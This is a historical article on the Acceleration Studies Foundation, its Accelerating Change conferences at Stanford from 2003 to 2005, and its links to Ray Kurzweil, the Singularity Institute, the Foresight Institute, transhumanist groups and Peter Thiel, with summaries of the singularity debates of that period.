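# The Acceleration Studies Foundation's ties to Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity Institute and the Singularity Summits

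## What was the Acceleration Studies Foundation, and what singularity community surrounded it?

The Acceleration Studies Foundation (ASF) is a small American nonprofit that studies why technological change keeps getting faster and what people might do about it. The futurist John Smart founded and leads it. From 2003 to 2005 it ran Accelerating Change, a yearly conference at Stanford University whose speakers included software executives, investors, science-fiction writers and people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades.

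Interest in the foundation's ties comes mostly from the first Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence held at Stanford in May 2006. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Singularity Summit*, MIRI says it founded the event with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Accelerating Change had advertised both men as speakers only eight months earlier, so the Summit may have grown out of that conference. Whether it did depends partly on what the foundation was and what a connection to it involved.

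### From a website to a foundation

Smart began with a website, SingularityWatch.com, which he started in 1999, according to Edge's short biography, *John Smart*. The site covered the technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which technology, usually smarter-than-human intelligence, changes the world in ways people cannot now predict. Its early text survives because Molloy (2000) pasted it into a message to a transhumanist mailing list. In it, Smart introduced himself as a teacher with ten years in private education who had been writing about the singularity full time for about a year. He offered three mailing lists, which differed in how much mail they sent, and told newcomers to buy one book immediately, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He added that a "Singularity Watcher" did not have to be convinced that the singularity was coming, or happy about it.

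Sources differ slightly on when the website gained a nonprofit organization. Chou's *Understanding the Singularity* (2003) dates the Institute for Accelerating Change to 2002, in notes on a talk that Smart gave to about 30 people in a Stanford student residence in May 2003. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's home page gives 2003. The group may have formed in 2002 and incorporated in 2003.

The organisation had three names in under two years. In a July 2003 press release, the Institute for Accelerating Change (2003) described itself as an educational nonprofit based in Los Angeles. By November 2004 it had become the Institute for the Study of Accelerating Change, the name used in conference publicity quoted in The World 2 Come's blog post *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004). The foundation's archived pages for the same conference now use the third name, Acceleration Studies Foundation (ASF),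 so someone must have edited them later, and anyone relying on the archive alone would date that name too early.

The final change of name came on 1 February 2005. In that day's newsletter, *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2005), the Acceleration Studies Foundation announced that it had "become a foundation" and was assembling an initial endowment. It also wanted a shorter name that still conveyed its stated mission of improving "collective understanding and management of accelerating technological change". The newsletter then had 3,100 readers. Besides the newsletter and the conference, the foundation supported Future Salons, local discussion groups that by mid-2005 met in Palo Alto, Los Angeles, Las Vegas and San Diego, with another in the virtual world Second Life.

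### The three conferences

The dates and titles below come from *Accelerating Change*, the Acceleration Studies Foundation's archive page for the series. The other figures come from publicity and newsletters of the time.

| Dates | Title | Speakers | Participants | Regular price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 September 2003 | Exploring the Future of Accelerating Change | 24 | about 270 | $395 |
| 5–7 November 2004 | Physical Space, Virtual Space, and Interface | 42 | 310 | $450 |
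| 16–18 September 2005 | Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Amplification | 45 (advertised) | 350 (advertised) | $400, rising to $450 in July |

Only the 2004 attendance figure is a direct count. Three weeks after that conference, the organisers reported 310 participants, including 35 from the press, in the foundation's *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2004). They said this was about 40 more than the previous year, which implies roughly 270 people in 2003, a little above the 250 they had planned for. The 2005 figure is less reliable because it comes from the foundation's *Banners and Promo Blurbs* (2005), text written before the event for supporters to paste into their websites. Elon University's *'Imagining the Internet' at Stanford University* (2005), a notice about one of the speakers, gives the attendance only as "hundreds".

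Prices depended on the date of booking. The door rate was $495 in 2003. In 2004, according to the foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), it was $550, with an early rate of $350. Students paid $150 in both years. The foundation's *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2005) for 30 June offered readers a price of $350 after a $50 discount, which implies a regular price of $400, with a $50 rise two days later. The foundation often said that it charged a third to a fifth of what its rivals did, but the range on its own list of rivals was wider. Its 2004 regular rate was a little under half the price of MIT's Emerging Technologies conference and about 15% of the price of the World Technology Summit.

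The singularity was on the conference programme every year, alongside other topics. The overview page of *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004) listed "What is the 'technological singularity'?" as one of six key questions, and its subthemes included internet telephony, offshoring, online games and micropayments. The lead sponsor was the business-software company SAP. The 2005 conference was more closely related to the singularity. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) announced Kurzweil as a keynote speaker, along with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who was to discuss how to avoid a "hard takeoff", a very fast move from human-level to far superhuman intelligence.

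The conference also looked more singularity-minded to some invitees than to others. Emerson (2003) advertised the first one as *The World's First Singularity Conference* on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence where supporters of the Singularity Institute gathered. Below that heading, the announcement described it as the first multidisciplinary conference on accelerating fields of science and technology. The heading's claim to be first was doubtful, since Smart himself had earlier listed a spring 2000 conference called "Confronting Singularity", organised by the Foresight Institute.

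### The groups around the foundation

Smart's early writing suggests which communities he belonged to, or at least read. On his website in 2000, he named Foresight, Transhumanism.com, Extropy and Edge as perhaps the leading general forums for discussing the singularity. A few months later, in *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) referred readers to most of the same forums and added the new venture that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, had started with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

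That venture was the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000. It came to focus mainly on what it called Friendly AI, advanced AI designed to have reliably beneficial goals.

The Foresight Institute is a California nonprofit that K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic scale. Judging by Peterson's part of the 2003 conference programme, the institute favoured open international development of the technology, with precautions against deliberate abuse.

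Two of the groups promoted transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits. The World Transhumanist Association was a membership organisation, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom chaired it in 2003. The Extropy Institute was older, and Smart associated it with Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Molloy posted the text of SingularityWatch to the institute's mailing list, the Extropians list.

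Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, published news and essays on AI and related technologies. It republished Smart's 2001 essay on the day the essay appeared on SingularityWatch.

These groups shared readers and a vocabulary, so they can look more united than they were. The word "singularity" itself caused confusion.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing several ideas together into "Singularity paste" and distinguished three schools of thought. For each he gave a modest core claim and a much stronger claim.

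He called the first school *accelerating change*. In this view, technology feeds on itself, so people who expect the future to bring about as much change as the past did expect too little. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. For example, Kurzweil forecast in 1999, in a passage Smart quoted on his website, that computers would match the memory capacity and computing speed of the human brain by around 2020. He based this on computer speed, which had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century and was by then doubling every twelve months.

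The *event horizon* school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all progress so far. Once something smarter takes over that work, the future becomes strange in a new way. Yudkowsky illustrated this with chess, where you could only know where the computer Deep Blue would move if you played as well as it did. He named Vinge as the school's advocate and credited him with the original use of the term. The school's strong claim is that the future past this point is "absolutely unpredictable". Vinge claimed less in the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he wrote only that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

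An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop. If people used brain-computer interfaces to become smarter, one of the first things they might do is design better interfaces, which would make them smarter again. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process runs away until it meets physical limits. He listed himself as an advocate alongside the statistician I. J. Good, who had published the idea in 1965.

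Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Predicting the year 2099 by extending today's computing trend through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that the trend survives that arrival. An intelligence explosion would break the trend, and an event horizon would make the prediction impossible.

Yudkowsky was himself a party to the dispute he was classifying, and his scheme fits clear positions better than mixed ones. He put Smart in the first school, with Kurzweil, which is about right, though the label leaves out parts of Smart's position.

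### Smart's developmental view

Smart thought of acceleration as a property of the universe, with human technology only the latest case. In the 2001 essay he traced a line from atoms and molecules through genes, neurons and ideas to machines. He argued that each stage processed information using less space, time, matter and energy than the one before. This was his answer to the standard objection that growth levels off in an S-curve. He accepted that any particular technology hits limits, but argued that computation moves to a new medium and continues.

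By 2003 Smart was framing this as a contrast between evolution and development. According to Chou, he told his Stanford audience that evolution is random and contingent, while development is predictable in its overall course. His key example was the thumbprints of identical twins, who grow the same thumbs from the same genes but with different fine ridges. On this view, autonomous machine intelligence is like the thumb, because it will arrive in roughly the same form whatever people do, while much of human history is like the ridges.

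In the talk, Smart divided the period since 1390 into technological eras, nearly all of them ten years shorter than the last (110 years, then 100, then 90, down to a decade), and placed the singularity at about 2060. The pattern depends on the choice of where each era begins and ends, and Chou's notes describe part of the scheme as a "caricature".

Smart believed people could influence the results. In his 2003 talk, he proposed that the future of the third world was "largely ours to choose", and one of his closing questions was what "control options" people had over increasingly autonomous computing. The foundation takes the same position on its home page, stating that humanity does not fully control accelerating change but is responsible for understanding the process and guiding it towards humane ends. It also concedes that science has yet to validate the processes the page describes.

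Smart's view doesn't fit neatly into any of Yudkowsky's three schools. He expected smooth acceleration, but by 2000 he was also writing of a "runaway positive feedback loop" once computers could evolve without human help, which is close to an intelligence explosion. He explicitly rejected the idea that the future beyond the singularity would be unintelligible. He probably differed from the Singularity Institute more in practice than in theory. Public education and foresight make sense if machine intelligence is a developmental stage that tends to turn out well. But if it could arrive in a sudden runaway, much depends on the goals its designers give it, so the sensible project is Friendly AI.

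### What an advisory seat meant

Many of the foundation's links to these groups run through its advisory boards. The fullest account of the advisers' role is the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *ASF Governance, Change Leaders, and Workgroups*, an undated page whose lists cannot be tied to any one year. It describes advisers as well-known, well-connected or highly qualified people who "lend their credibility to ASF via an advisory position". They received a status report every quarter and replied with advice "as time and interest allow". The executives managed the organisation, under a separate board of directors.

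Advisers did not have to agree with Smart. They were all supposed to regard accelerating change as important and understudied, but the foundation said it also wanted contrarians, including people who suspected that the present acceleration was an illusion of perspective or would not last. In 2001 Smart had called arguments from S-curves "astonishingly irrelevant" to the growth of information processing, but on this page the foundation admits that nobody has yet properly reconciled continuous acceleration with S-curves. It also accepts the forecaster Ted Modis's verdict that the field is "at best a 'para-science'".

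The foundation hoped for 100 advisers on each of ten boards. The page lists about 90 in total, including Kurzweil, in categories ranging from science and business to a student board. It also has a directory of "change leaders", who the foundation says are not affiliated with it.

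## How was Ray Kurzweil connected to the foundation?

Kurzweil gave keynotes at the foundation's 2003 and 2005 conferences and sat on one of its advisory boards. His website, KurzweilAI.net, publicised the conferences and sponsored two of them. He was a prominent supporter, but he does not appear among the foundation's officers, and he seems not to have spoken at the 2004 conference.

### Adviser and sponsor

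The Acceleration Studies Foundation listed Kurzweil as one of 16 members of its Technology Advisory Board, along with Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In this role, Kurzweil mostly lent his name. His entry mentions his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, so it probably dates from that year or later, but it is unclear when he joined.

The same page does not list Kurzweil among the foundation's four executives, seven directors or associates (volunteers and colleagues who helped with its projects). This does not rule out an earlier role, but the publicity for 2003 presents Smart as the head of the organisation and Kurzweil only as a speaker. By contrast, MIRI describes Kurzweil as a co-founder of the Singularity Summit, and CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* (2006) reported that he also spoke there.

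Kurzweil's website was involved in all three years. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003) gave the site's readers a "first opportunity" to book the 2003 conference for $295, or $100 for students. This was a modest favour, since two weeks later the organisers advertised the same price and 4 August deadline to everyone.

The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Sponsors Directory* (2004) lists KurzweilAI.net as one of several media sponsors, together with sites about nanotechnology and virtual worlds. The *Sponsors Directory* (2005) lists KurzweilAI.net as a bronze sponsor, the lowest tier. Neither directory gives amounts, and the support may not have been cash, since iRobot, another bronze sponsor, donated five robot vacuum cleaners as contest prizes.

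The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *The Accelerating Change 2004 Conference Is This Weekend!* (2004), published three days before the conference opened, gives the full list of speakers and moderators, and Kurzweil is not on it. He could have been added late, but the organisers would have had every reason to advertise him.

Kurzweil's way of thinking was still present in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *What is Accelerating Change?* (2004), which said that several areas of computing had kept accelerating through the twentieth century, "even independent of economic recession". A year earlier, the organisers had credited much the same finding to his data.

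### The 2003 keynote

Kurzweil was to speak at the first conference from Boston, through a "3D Telepresence Lectern" made by Teleportec. In its July press release, the Institute for Accelerating Change said that he would discuss trends of acceleration and that the biologist Michael Denton and the philosopher Ilkka Tuomi would critique him. By mid-August the critique had become a debate, according to a second press release that Emerson (2003) forwarded to SL4 in *Technological Acceleration*. Kurzweil would now present the law of accelerating returns and then debate Denton and Tuomi in turn.

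The 3D link failed, according to an attendee blogging from the hall, who also reported trouble with the sound and said someone in the audience had called out that technology was decelerating. Kurzweil must have taken part by some other means, because the same attendee described a three-way argument that morning between him, Denton and Tuomi. Much of it was about whether machines were approaching human levels of lifelike behaviour. They also bickered a good deal over graphs. The attendee typed this on a phone between sessions and did not record who argued what. The August press release and the speakers' own writings give a better idea of their positions.

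### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds up because each advance supplies better tools for making the next one. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation's design. He also argued that innovators try to improve things by multiples, such as by doubling a machine's speed. Ten doublings make a machine 1,024 times as fast.

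Kurzweil applied this arithmetic to progress as a whole in an article for *The Futurist*, part of a 2006 feature that Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade and measured progress in years at the year-2000 rate. If each decade is counted at the rate it ends with, the 2000s are worth 20 years of progress, the 2010s 40 and the 2020s 80. The last decade of the century, after ten doublings, is worth 10,240. The total is 20,460, which matches Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of 20,000 years of progress".

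Going backwards, the 1990s count as 10 years of progress, the 1980s as 5 and the 1970s as 2.5, so the whole twentieth century comes to just under 20. Kurzweil gives the same figure, which is why he expected about a thousand times as much progress in this century as in the last. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the totals for this century and the last fall to about 14,800 and 14, but the ratio stays the same.

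The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the same method would give 1,240 years of progress for the century. Kurzweil's assumption is about what he called the "paradigm-shift rate", which is much harder to measure than processor speed.

### Denton's objection

The organisers billed Denton as a vitalist, someone who thinks living things have something that other matter lacks. By their account, he proposed that living proteins have unique emergent properties, which the whole has but its parts do not, and that technology will not easily model them and may never do so.

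Denton could accept all of Kurzweil's graphs and still hold this view, because computers might keep doubling in speed for a century without acquiring whatever living systems have. But he would also need a reason to think that intelligence depends on it. A machine might match human thinking without reproducing the behaviour of proteins, so Denton could be right about biology and the singularity could still arrive.

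The objection is a bigger problem for the route Kurzweil had in mind. In the *Futurist* article, he expected artificial intelligence to be based at least partly on a human-made version of a working human brain, which engineers would build from very detailed scans. If neurons had some essential property that nobody could model, that project would stall. Kurzweil's view of biology was almost the opposite of Denton's. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that biology will never match what people can engineer once they understand life's principles of operation.

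### Tuomi's objection

Tuomi criticized Moore's Law, which is usually quoted as the claim that computing power doubles every 18 months. His paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* showed that the name covers several different claims. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and predicted a doubling about every two years. Other people changed this to 18 months, first for transistors, then for processor power, and then for computing power at a fixed cost. Data that fit one version may not fit another. Tuomi thought people had chosen their evidence to suit, and he concluded that Moore's Law "never was valid".

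One of his examples is Moore's own 1975 review of the evidence. Since 1959, chips had become about 20 times larger and components about 32 times denser, a combined 640-fold increase. The first chip had one transistor, so these two changes would produce a chip with 640 components. Moore instead used about 64,000, close to the 65,000 he had forecast ten years before, and attributed the missing factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". But the memory chip he relied on held only 16,384 bits, and he had plotted it at roughly 32,000 components. Intel's first 64-kilobit device came out in 1979.

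This is a good reason to distrust the exact rate, but a weaker reason to doubt exponential growth, since going from one component to 32,000 in 16 years still takes 15 doublings. Tuomi did not dispute that chips had developed quickly, but he denied that a law explained it.

The August press release and Tuomi's paper give different causes for that growth. According to the organisers, Tuomi held that supply did not drive processor innovation, because users kept finding new social uses for chips faster than engineers could improve them. In the paper he wrote nearly the opposite, that the supply of technology had determined development for three decades and the needs of end users had mattered little. He may have changed his mind, or the organisers may have garbled his view. The two accounts are more alike on the future. Tuomi argues in the paper that the industry grew up under special economic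 conditions, which were changing as chips became important to the wider economy. According to the press release, he said that social innovation will ultimately determine the future of semiconductors.

If the paper is the better guide, Kurzweil and Tuomi agreed about more than the billing suggested. Both thought that progress in chips had been largely independent of ordinary economic demand. Kurzweil saw this as a general tendency of technology, while Tuomi saw it as the unusual history of one industry, which gives little reason to expect the trend to continue. But Kurzweil applied his law to all technology and to the evolution of life, so the end of one trend in silicon would not refute it, although he would lose some of his best-measured evidence.

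### The 2005 keynote and the book

Kurzweil's 2005 talk, "When Humans Transcend Biology", took its title from the subtitle of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, and the foundation promoted the conference and the book together. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Press* (2005) lists a 22 July press release announcing that the book would debut at the conference. It would not reach bookshops until 22 September, four days after the conference closed.

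Kurzweil agreed to give away signed advance copies. KurzweilAI promised them to the first 250 attendees, but a week later the Acceleration Studies Foundation promised them to the first 200 registrants in *Accelerating Change 2005 kicks off in 10 days* (2005). One blogger who attended reported receiving a copy for registering early.

Emerson (2005), in *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, also offered a signed advance copy of the book, "in partnership with Ray Kurzweil", to anyone who gave the Singularity Institute $200 or more. The giveaway at the Stanford conference is therefore evidence that Kurzweil was willing to help the foundation, but not that he favoured it over other groups.

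The talk covered the next 25 years. According to the summary in IT Conversations' *Podcasts* (2005), Kurzweil predicted large advances against disease and ageing, and technology that would augment the human mind, until the line between biology and technology stopped mattering. He defended long-range forecasting by comparing it to physics, where the behaviour of a large group can be predictable even when that of a single item is nearly impossible to predict. The summary calls his vision "unequivocally positive".

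Moira Gunn, the host of the radio programme *Tech Nation*, then interviewed him on stage and moderated questions from the audience. The topics included the environmental effects of technologies nobody can yet imagine, the future of education, and how the singularity would affect people's sex lives. Kurzweil said that the body constantly renews its cells while the pattern that makes a person unique persists. He argued that new technologies seldom replace old ways entirely and mostly add to people's options.

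The foundation had advertised a somewhat tougher discussion. In its newsletter, it called the book's case "provocative" and asked what the major risks were, what might prevent or delay the scenario, and how to protect the freedom of people who wanted no part in it. In the slides for his own keynote, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge used the book as an example of a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute.

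### Where Smart and Kurzweil differed

Six months after the conference, Smart set out his disagreements with Kurzweil in a short commentary, *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006). The Futurist published it beside Kurzweil's article, and KurzweilAI.net reprinted it. Smart accepted Kurzweil's central claim. He praised Kurzweil for a "major contribution" in explaining the curves of technological acceleration, and he agreed that many trends in computing are predictable even when nobody knows which devices will continue them. Kurzweil makes nearly the same point in his comparison with physics.

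Kurzweil attributed the curves to feedback, with better tools leading to still better ones. Smart instead applied his own 2001 theory to Kurzweil's data, in which technologies need less energy, space and time the longer people use them.

Smart's main objection concerned biology. Kurzweil expected people to feel the full effects of a genetics revolution by 2020, and he cited an estimate by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to 150. Smart saw "nothing on the horizon" that would take people beyond their natural limits. He considered biology too frail, slow and complex for that, and too well defended by its molecular machinery and by social custom. He added that by the time people could substantially improve their bodies, they probably wouldn't want to, because technology would offer them more interesting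 places to be.

Kurzweil agreed with Smart that biology would eventually be surpassed, and wrote that real longevity would come only when people moved away from their biological bodies entirely. They disagreed about whether improved biology would achieve much before then. They also differed on dates. Kurzweil expected strong AI, meaning machines that exceed human thinking ability, around 2029, and machine intelligence far beyond ours by the mid-2040s. In his 2003 scheme, Smart had put the singularity at about 2060.

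Smart gave people a smaller role in this process, calling them "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" and machines their "technological progeny". Kurzweil agreed that nobody could control a superintelligence, but he wanted to count it as human because it would come from human civilisation. He closed his article by rejecting the common view that science keeps demoting humanity, writing that "it turns out we are central".

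## Which people linked it to the Singularity Institute, transhumanist groups and the Foresight Institute?

Tyler Emerson was the closest personal link to the Singularity Institute. He helped run the foundation in 2003 and took charge of the institute in March 2004. Nobody else made a comparable move between the foundation and one of these groups. Most of the other links are a single talk, an advisory seat or exchanged publicity, and several are undated or date from after the conferences.

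### Tyler Emerson's move

In September 2003, Emerson spoke as vice president of what was then the Institute for Accelerating Change in a press release that survives as Nanotechnology Now's *Emerging Community Asks Big Questions About Accelerating Change* (2003). He described the conference dinner, where each table of eight would discuss one "challenge question", such as what global IT services meant for small businesses.

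Emerson posted a version of the release to SL4 the same week, with a code that gave the list's readers $50 off. His "Singularity Conference" heading suited that audience, but the theme predated his post. In July, *Accelerating Change Conference 10*, a notice by gui noir on the technology site Slashdot, had quoted a description of the conference that listed "the consequences of a technological singularity" as a topic.

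The Singularity Institute announced Emerson as its executive director on 4 March 2004, less than six months after the conference. The institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, lists his specialities as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. His task was to build a "larger and more cohesive community" with the resources to develop Friendly AI. The institute was then very small. Its donors for March and April gave $8,600 in single gifts, $7,000 of it from one person, plus $280 a month in regular gifts. It was also looking for major donors to match a $10,000 appeal to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

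It is unclear why the institute chose Emerson. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told SL4 in April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director, so the vacancy predated the conference. Helping to organise an event for about 270 people at Stanford must have been a good qualification. But Emerson also posted on SL4, and he could have met the institute's supporters there without Smart's help.

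He seems to have left the Acceleration Studies Foundation completely. Its undated governance page does not list him as an officer, associate, adviser or notable volunteer.

Emerson had a large effect on the Singularity Institute. He led it when it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and when it started the Singularity Summit. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a 2006 post on a life-extension blog, said that the institute had changed since his arrival from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group. His role is the best reason to think that the foundation mattered to the institute's later history, though this rests on what one person may have learned at the foundation.

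### Michael Anissimov and Ben Goertzel

Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for the Singularity Institute for two years, became its advocacy director in April 2004, a month after Emerson's appointment. His new job included representing the institute at conferences. He also sat on the foundation's Individual Advisory Board, whose members included writers on spirituality and personal growth as well as futurists. The foundation identifies him there only as webmaster of AcceleratingFuture.com. He could have joined the board before or after he joined the institute's staff, and he probably served in a personal capacity.

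Ben Goertzel's connection was weaker than it looks. He spoke at the 2003 conference, sat on the foundation's Technology Advisory Board and later became the Singularity Institute's director of research. His 2003 topic was close to the institute's interests. He planned to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle many kinds of problem) would play a leading part in this century's technology, and that its spread through other fields might be the transition to a singularity.

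But Goertzel was running his own company, Biomind, at the time of the talk. He became the Singularity Institute's research director in 2007, a year after the first Summit, and according to Timelines, he worked there only on projects related to OpenCog, an AI project the institute helped fund. During the years of Accelerating Change, he connected the foundation to people trying to build general AI, but not yet to the institute.

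### Peter Thiel's support for both organisations

Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was the only platinum sponsor of Accelerating Change 2005. The Acceleration Studies Foundation placed Clarium second in its sponsors directory, behind SAP. The foundation also thanks Thiel personally on its governance page, as an "AC Supporter", but does not say how much he contributed.

Thiel probably did not speak at the conference. The Acceleration Studies Foundation named him as a speaker in the blurbs it wrote for supporters' websites. But he was not among the 49 people the Acceleration Studies Foundation (2005) listed in its newsletter ten days before the event, and that list included even the emcees, moderators and tutors. In its April newsletter, the Acceleration Studies Foundation (2005) had also advertised Eric Boehnisch-Volkmann, president of the software company DEVONtechnologies, who had dropped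 out by September, although his company remained a sponsor. Thiel might have rejoined the programme at the last minute, but there is no evidence that he did.

Three months after the conference, on 20 December 2005, Thiel began matching donations to the Singularity Institute up to a limit of $100,000, ten times the size of its 2004 appeal. Donors reached the limit by 19 February, when the offer ended. Thiel had joined the institute's board of advisors six days earlier.

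Thiel backed both organisations in the eight months before the Summit. The order of events suggests that he may have found the Singularity Institute through the foundation, but the documents don't establish this. When the writer at Fight Aging! credited Emerson with winning Thiel over, Emerson replied that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's vision and objectives, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work". An executive director would be likely to say something like this, and it doesn't tell us how the two first met.

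### Was Yudkowsky ever there?

It is hard to confirm that Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known figure, attended any of the conferences. Emerson named 18 of the 24 planned speakers for 2003, and Yudkowsky is not among them. He is also not on the September 2005 list, and neither list includes Emerson or Anissimov.

According to a Timelines entry for 2005, the institute gave presentations on AI and existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) "at Stanford" and two other places. The Stanford event could conceivably have been Accelerating Change, but the speaker list makes another event there more likely.

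Yudkowsky, Emerson and Anissimov could each have been in the audience. For the 2004 conference, the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Participant Statements* contains 33 short self-descriptions that people chose to submit for the handbook. None is by any of the three, but 310 people took part, so this is weak evidence that they stayed away.

The institute sponsored TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual meeting, in 2004 and 2005, but it does not appear in the foundation's 2005 sponsors directory. As an organisation, it seems to have had closer relations with the transhumanists than with Smart's foundation.

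### The Foresight Institute

Both co-founders of the Foresight Institute were on the 2003 programme. Drexler, then its chairman, planned to explain what he saw as nanotechnology's long-term goal, "nanofactories" that control matter precisely at the atomic level, and the research most likely to reach it quickly and safely. Peterson, then its president, was to cover benefits, risks and policy. She also endorsed the event in its publicity, promising readers a "Who's Who" of forward-looking thinkers.

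Peterson's tie seems to have lasted longer. An undated Acceleration Studies Foundation list includes her as one of about 70 consulting and research associates. The foundation regularly asked them to review or contribute to projects, which suggests more contact than an advisory seat did. In August 2004, the Foresight Institute (2004) announced that Scott Mize would replace Peterson as its president and that she would stay as vice president for policy, legislation and education. Drexler has no listed role at the foundation.

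Neither of them was on the 2005 programme, but the two organisations were still exchanging publicity. In its newsletter of 6 September, the Acceleration Studies Foundation offered readers $100 off the $695 price of Foresight's October conference if they registered by 1 September. That deadline had already passed, so someone had probably reused the text from an earlier notice.

The same newsletter offered an identical $100 discount for RoboNexus, a robotics trade show. Foresight and the robotics company evidently both thought the foundation's readers might buy tickets. Foresight's discount would not be much evidence of an alliance without Peterson's other involvement.

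### The transhumanists

Nick Bostrom spoke at the 2003 conference while he was chairman of the World Transhumanist Association. Emerson listed him twice in the advance publicity, once with that title and once for his book *Anthropic Bias*. The book is about observation selection effects, the distortions that arise when evidence depends on there being someone to observe it. The advertised topics included "Observation Selection Theory" but not transhumanism, so Bostrom probably spoke mainly as a philosopher.

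James Hughes, the association's secretary, sat on the same advisory board as Anissimov. George Dvorsky, a transhumanist writer and the editor of the website Betterhumans, was on the Cultural Advisory Board and was also a consulting associate. The dates of their appointments, like those of the other advisers, are unknown.

In the Singularity Institute's bulletin, Emerson named seven speakers for TransVision 2004, a transhumanist event. Three of them had links to the foundation: Bostrom, Hughes and the author Howard Bloom, who was on the 2003 programme and the Cultural Advisory Board.

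Kurzweil, Goertzel, Anissimov, Hughes and Dvorsky were only five of the foundation's roughly 90 advisers. The rest included the chief scientist of NASA's Langley Research Center, a director of Police Futurists International, several science-fiction writers and many management consultants. Someone who knew only the singularity community could easily notice the familiar names and overestimate their share of the foundation.

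### How far the audiences overlapped

The 2004 participant statements are the most direct evidence of who came. One attendee listed the Singularity Institute and Foresight among the organisations he supported, and cited Yudkowsky on the risks of AI. Two others recommended Foresight, and one of them also named the Extropy Institute. A fourth person, who designed weblog software, considered "the creation of friendly AI to be key". Peter Voss, founder of a company trying to build general AI, expected the singularity in less than ten years.

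Most of the others wrote instead about broadband access, digital copyright, architecture, classroom teaching, renewable energy and how to find files on a hard drive. Several worried about privacy.

Only about a tenth of participants submitted a statement, and they chose what to mention. People with a cause to promote may have been more likely to write one, while some supporters of the Singularity Institute may not have mentioned it. The statements show that the audiences overlapped, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how much. They also come from the year when the conference had the least to do with AI.

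A post on the blog The Longest Now gives a similar impression of that conference. The blogger put attendance at about 300 and was amused to watch "older developers and businessmen, in their 30s," discussing the antisocial behaviour of children and "swordbearing trolls" in an online game.

The discount on SL4 is even weaker evidence. It shows that Emerson expected some of the list's readers to be interested, but not how many came. The foundation also routinely used such codes in its marketing. In 2005 it gave the same $50 discount to anyone who used the code "AC2005-FRIENDS", and it offered to make custom codes for suitable groups.

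### Software companies and virtual worlds

The foundation's ties to SAP, its lead sponsor, were at least as close as most of these. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Conference Producers* lists Mark Finnern, who managed a collaboration area for SAP's software developers, as co-producer of the 2004 conference with Smart. SAP Labs hosted the Friday reception in 2005. SAP's Shai Agassi gave a keynote in 2004 that covered event-driven architecture, a way of automating a company's transactions, according to the foundation's December newsletter (Acceleration Studies Foundation, 2004).

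Executives and investors took part in the conference from the start. The 2003 speakers included the chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, whose firm later sponsored the conference. Jurvetson also moderated one of the 2004 debates, in which the writer David Brin and Brad Templeton argued over the benefits and drawbacks of transparency, according to the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004 Debates*.

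Virtual worlds were even more prominent that year. In February 2005 the Acceleration Studies Foundation (2005) told its readers that a talk on the subject by Cory Ondrejka, of the company behind Second Life, had been one of the conference's favourites. The programme also included a debate between the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the game designer Will Wright, and a panel on real money in virtual economies.

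Jerry Paffendorf, the foundation's community director, launched its discussion group in Second Life in April 2005. He was also a leading organiser of the first Second Life Community Convention that October. The foundation claimed a "founding role" in the convention, but made no such claim about any Singularity Institute or World Transhumanist Association event.

Even in 2005, when AI was half of the official theme, the programme was mixed. Vinge and Kurzweil shared it with the co-creator of the Firefox browser, a speaker on internet television, a nutrition researcher and Sister Denise Lawrence, who was to discuss meditation. Groups from the American Cancer Society, the FBI and Omidyar.net, an online community for people working on social causes, held meetings alongside the conference.

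### Building AI and studying acceleration

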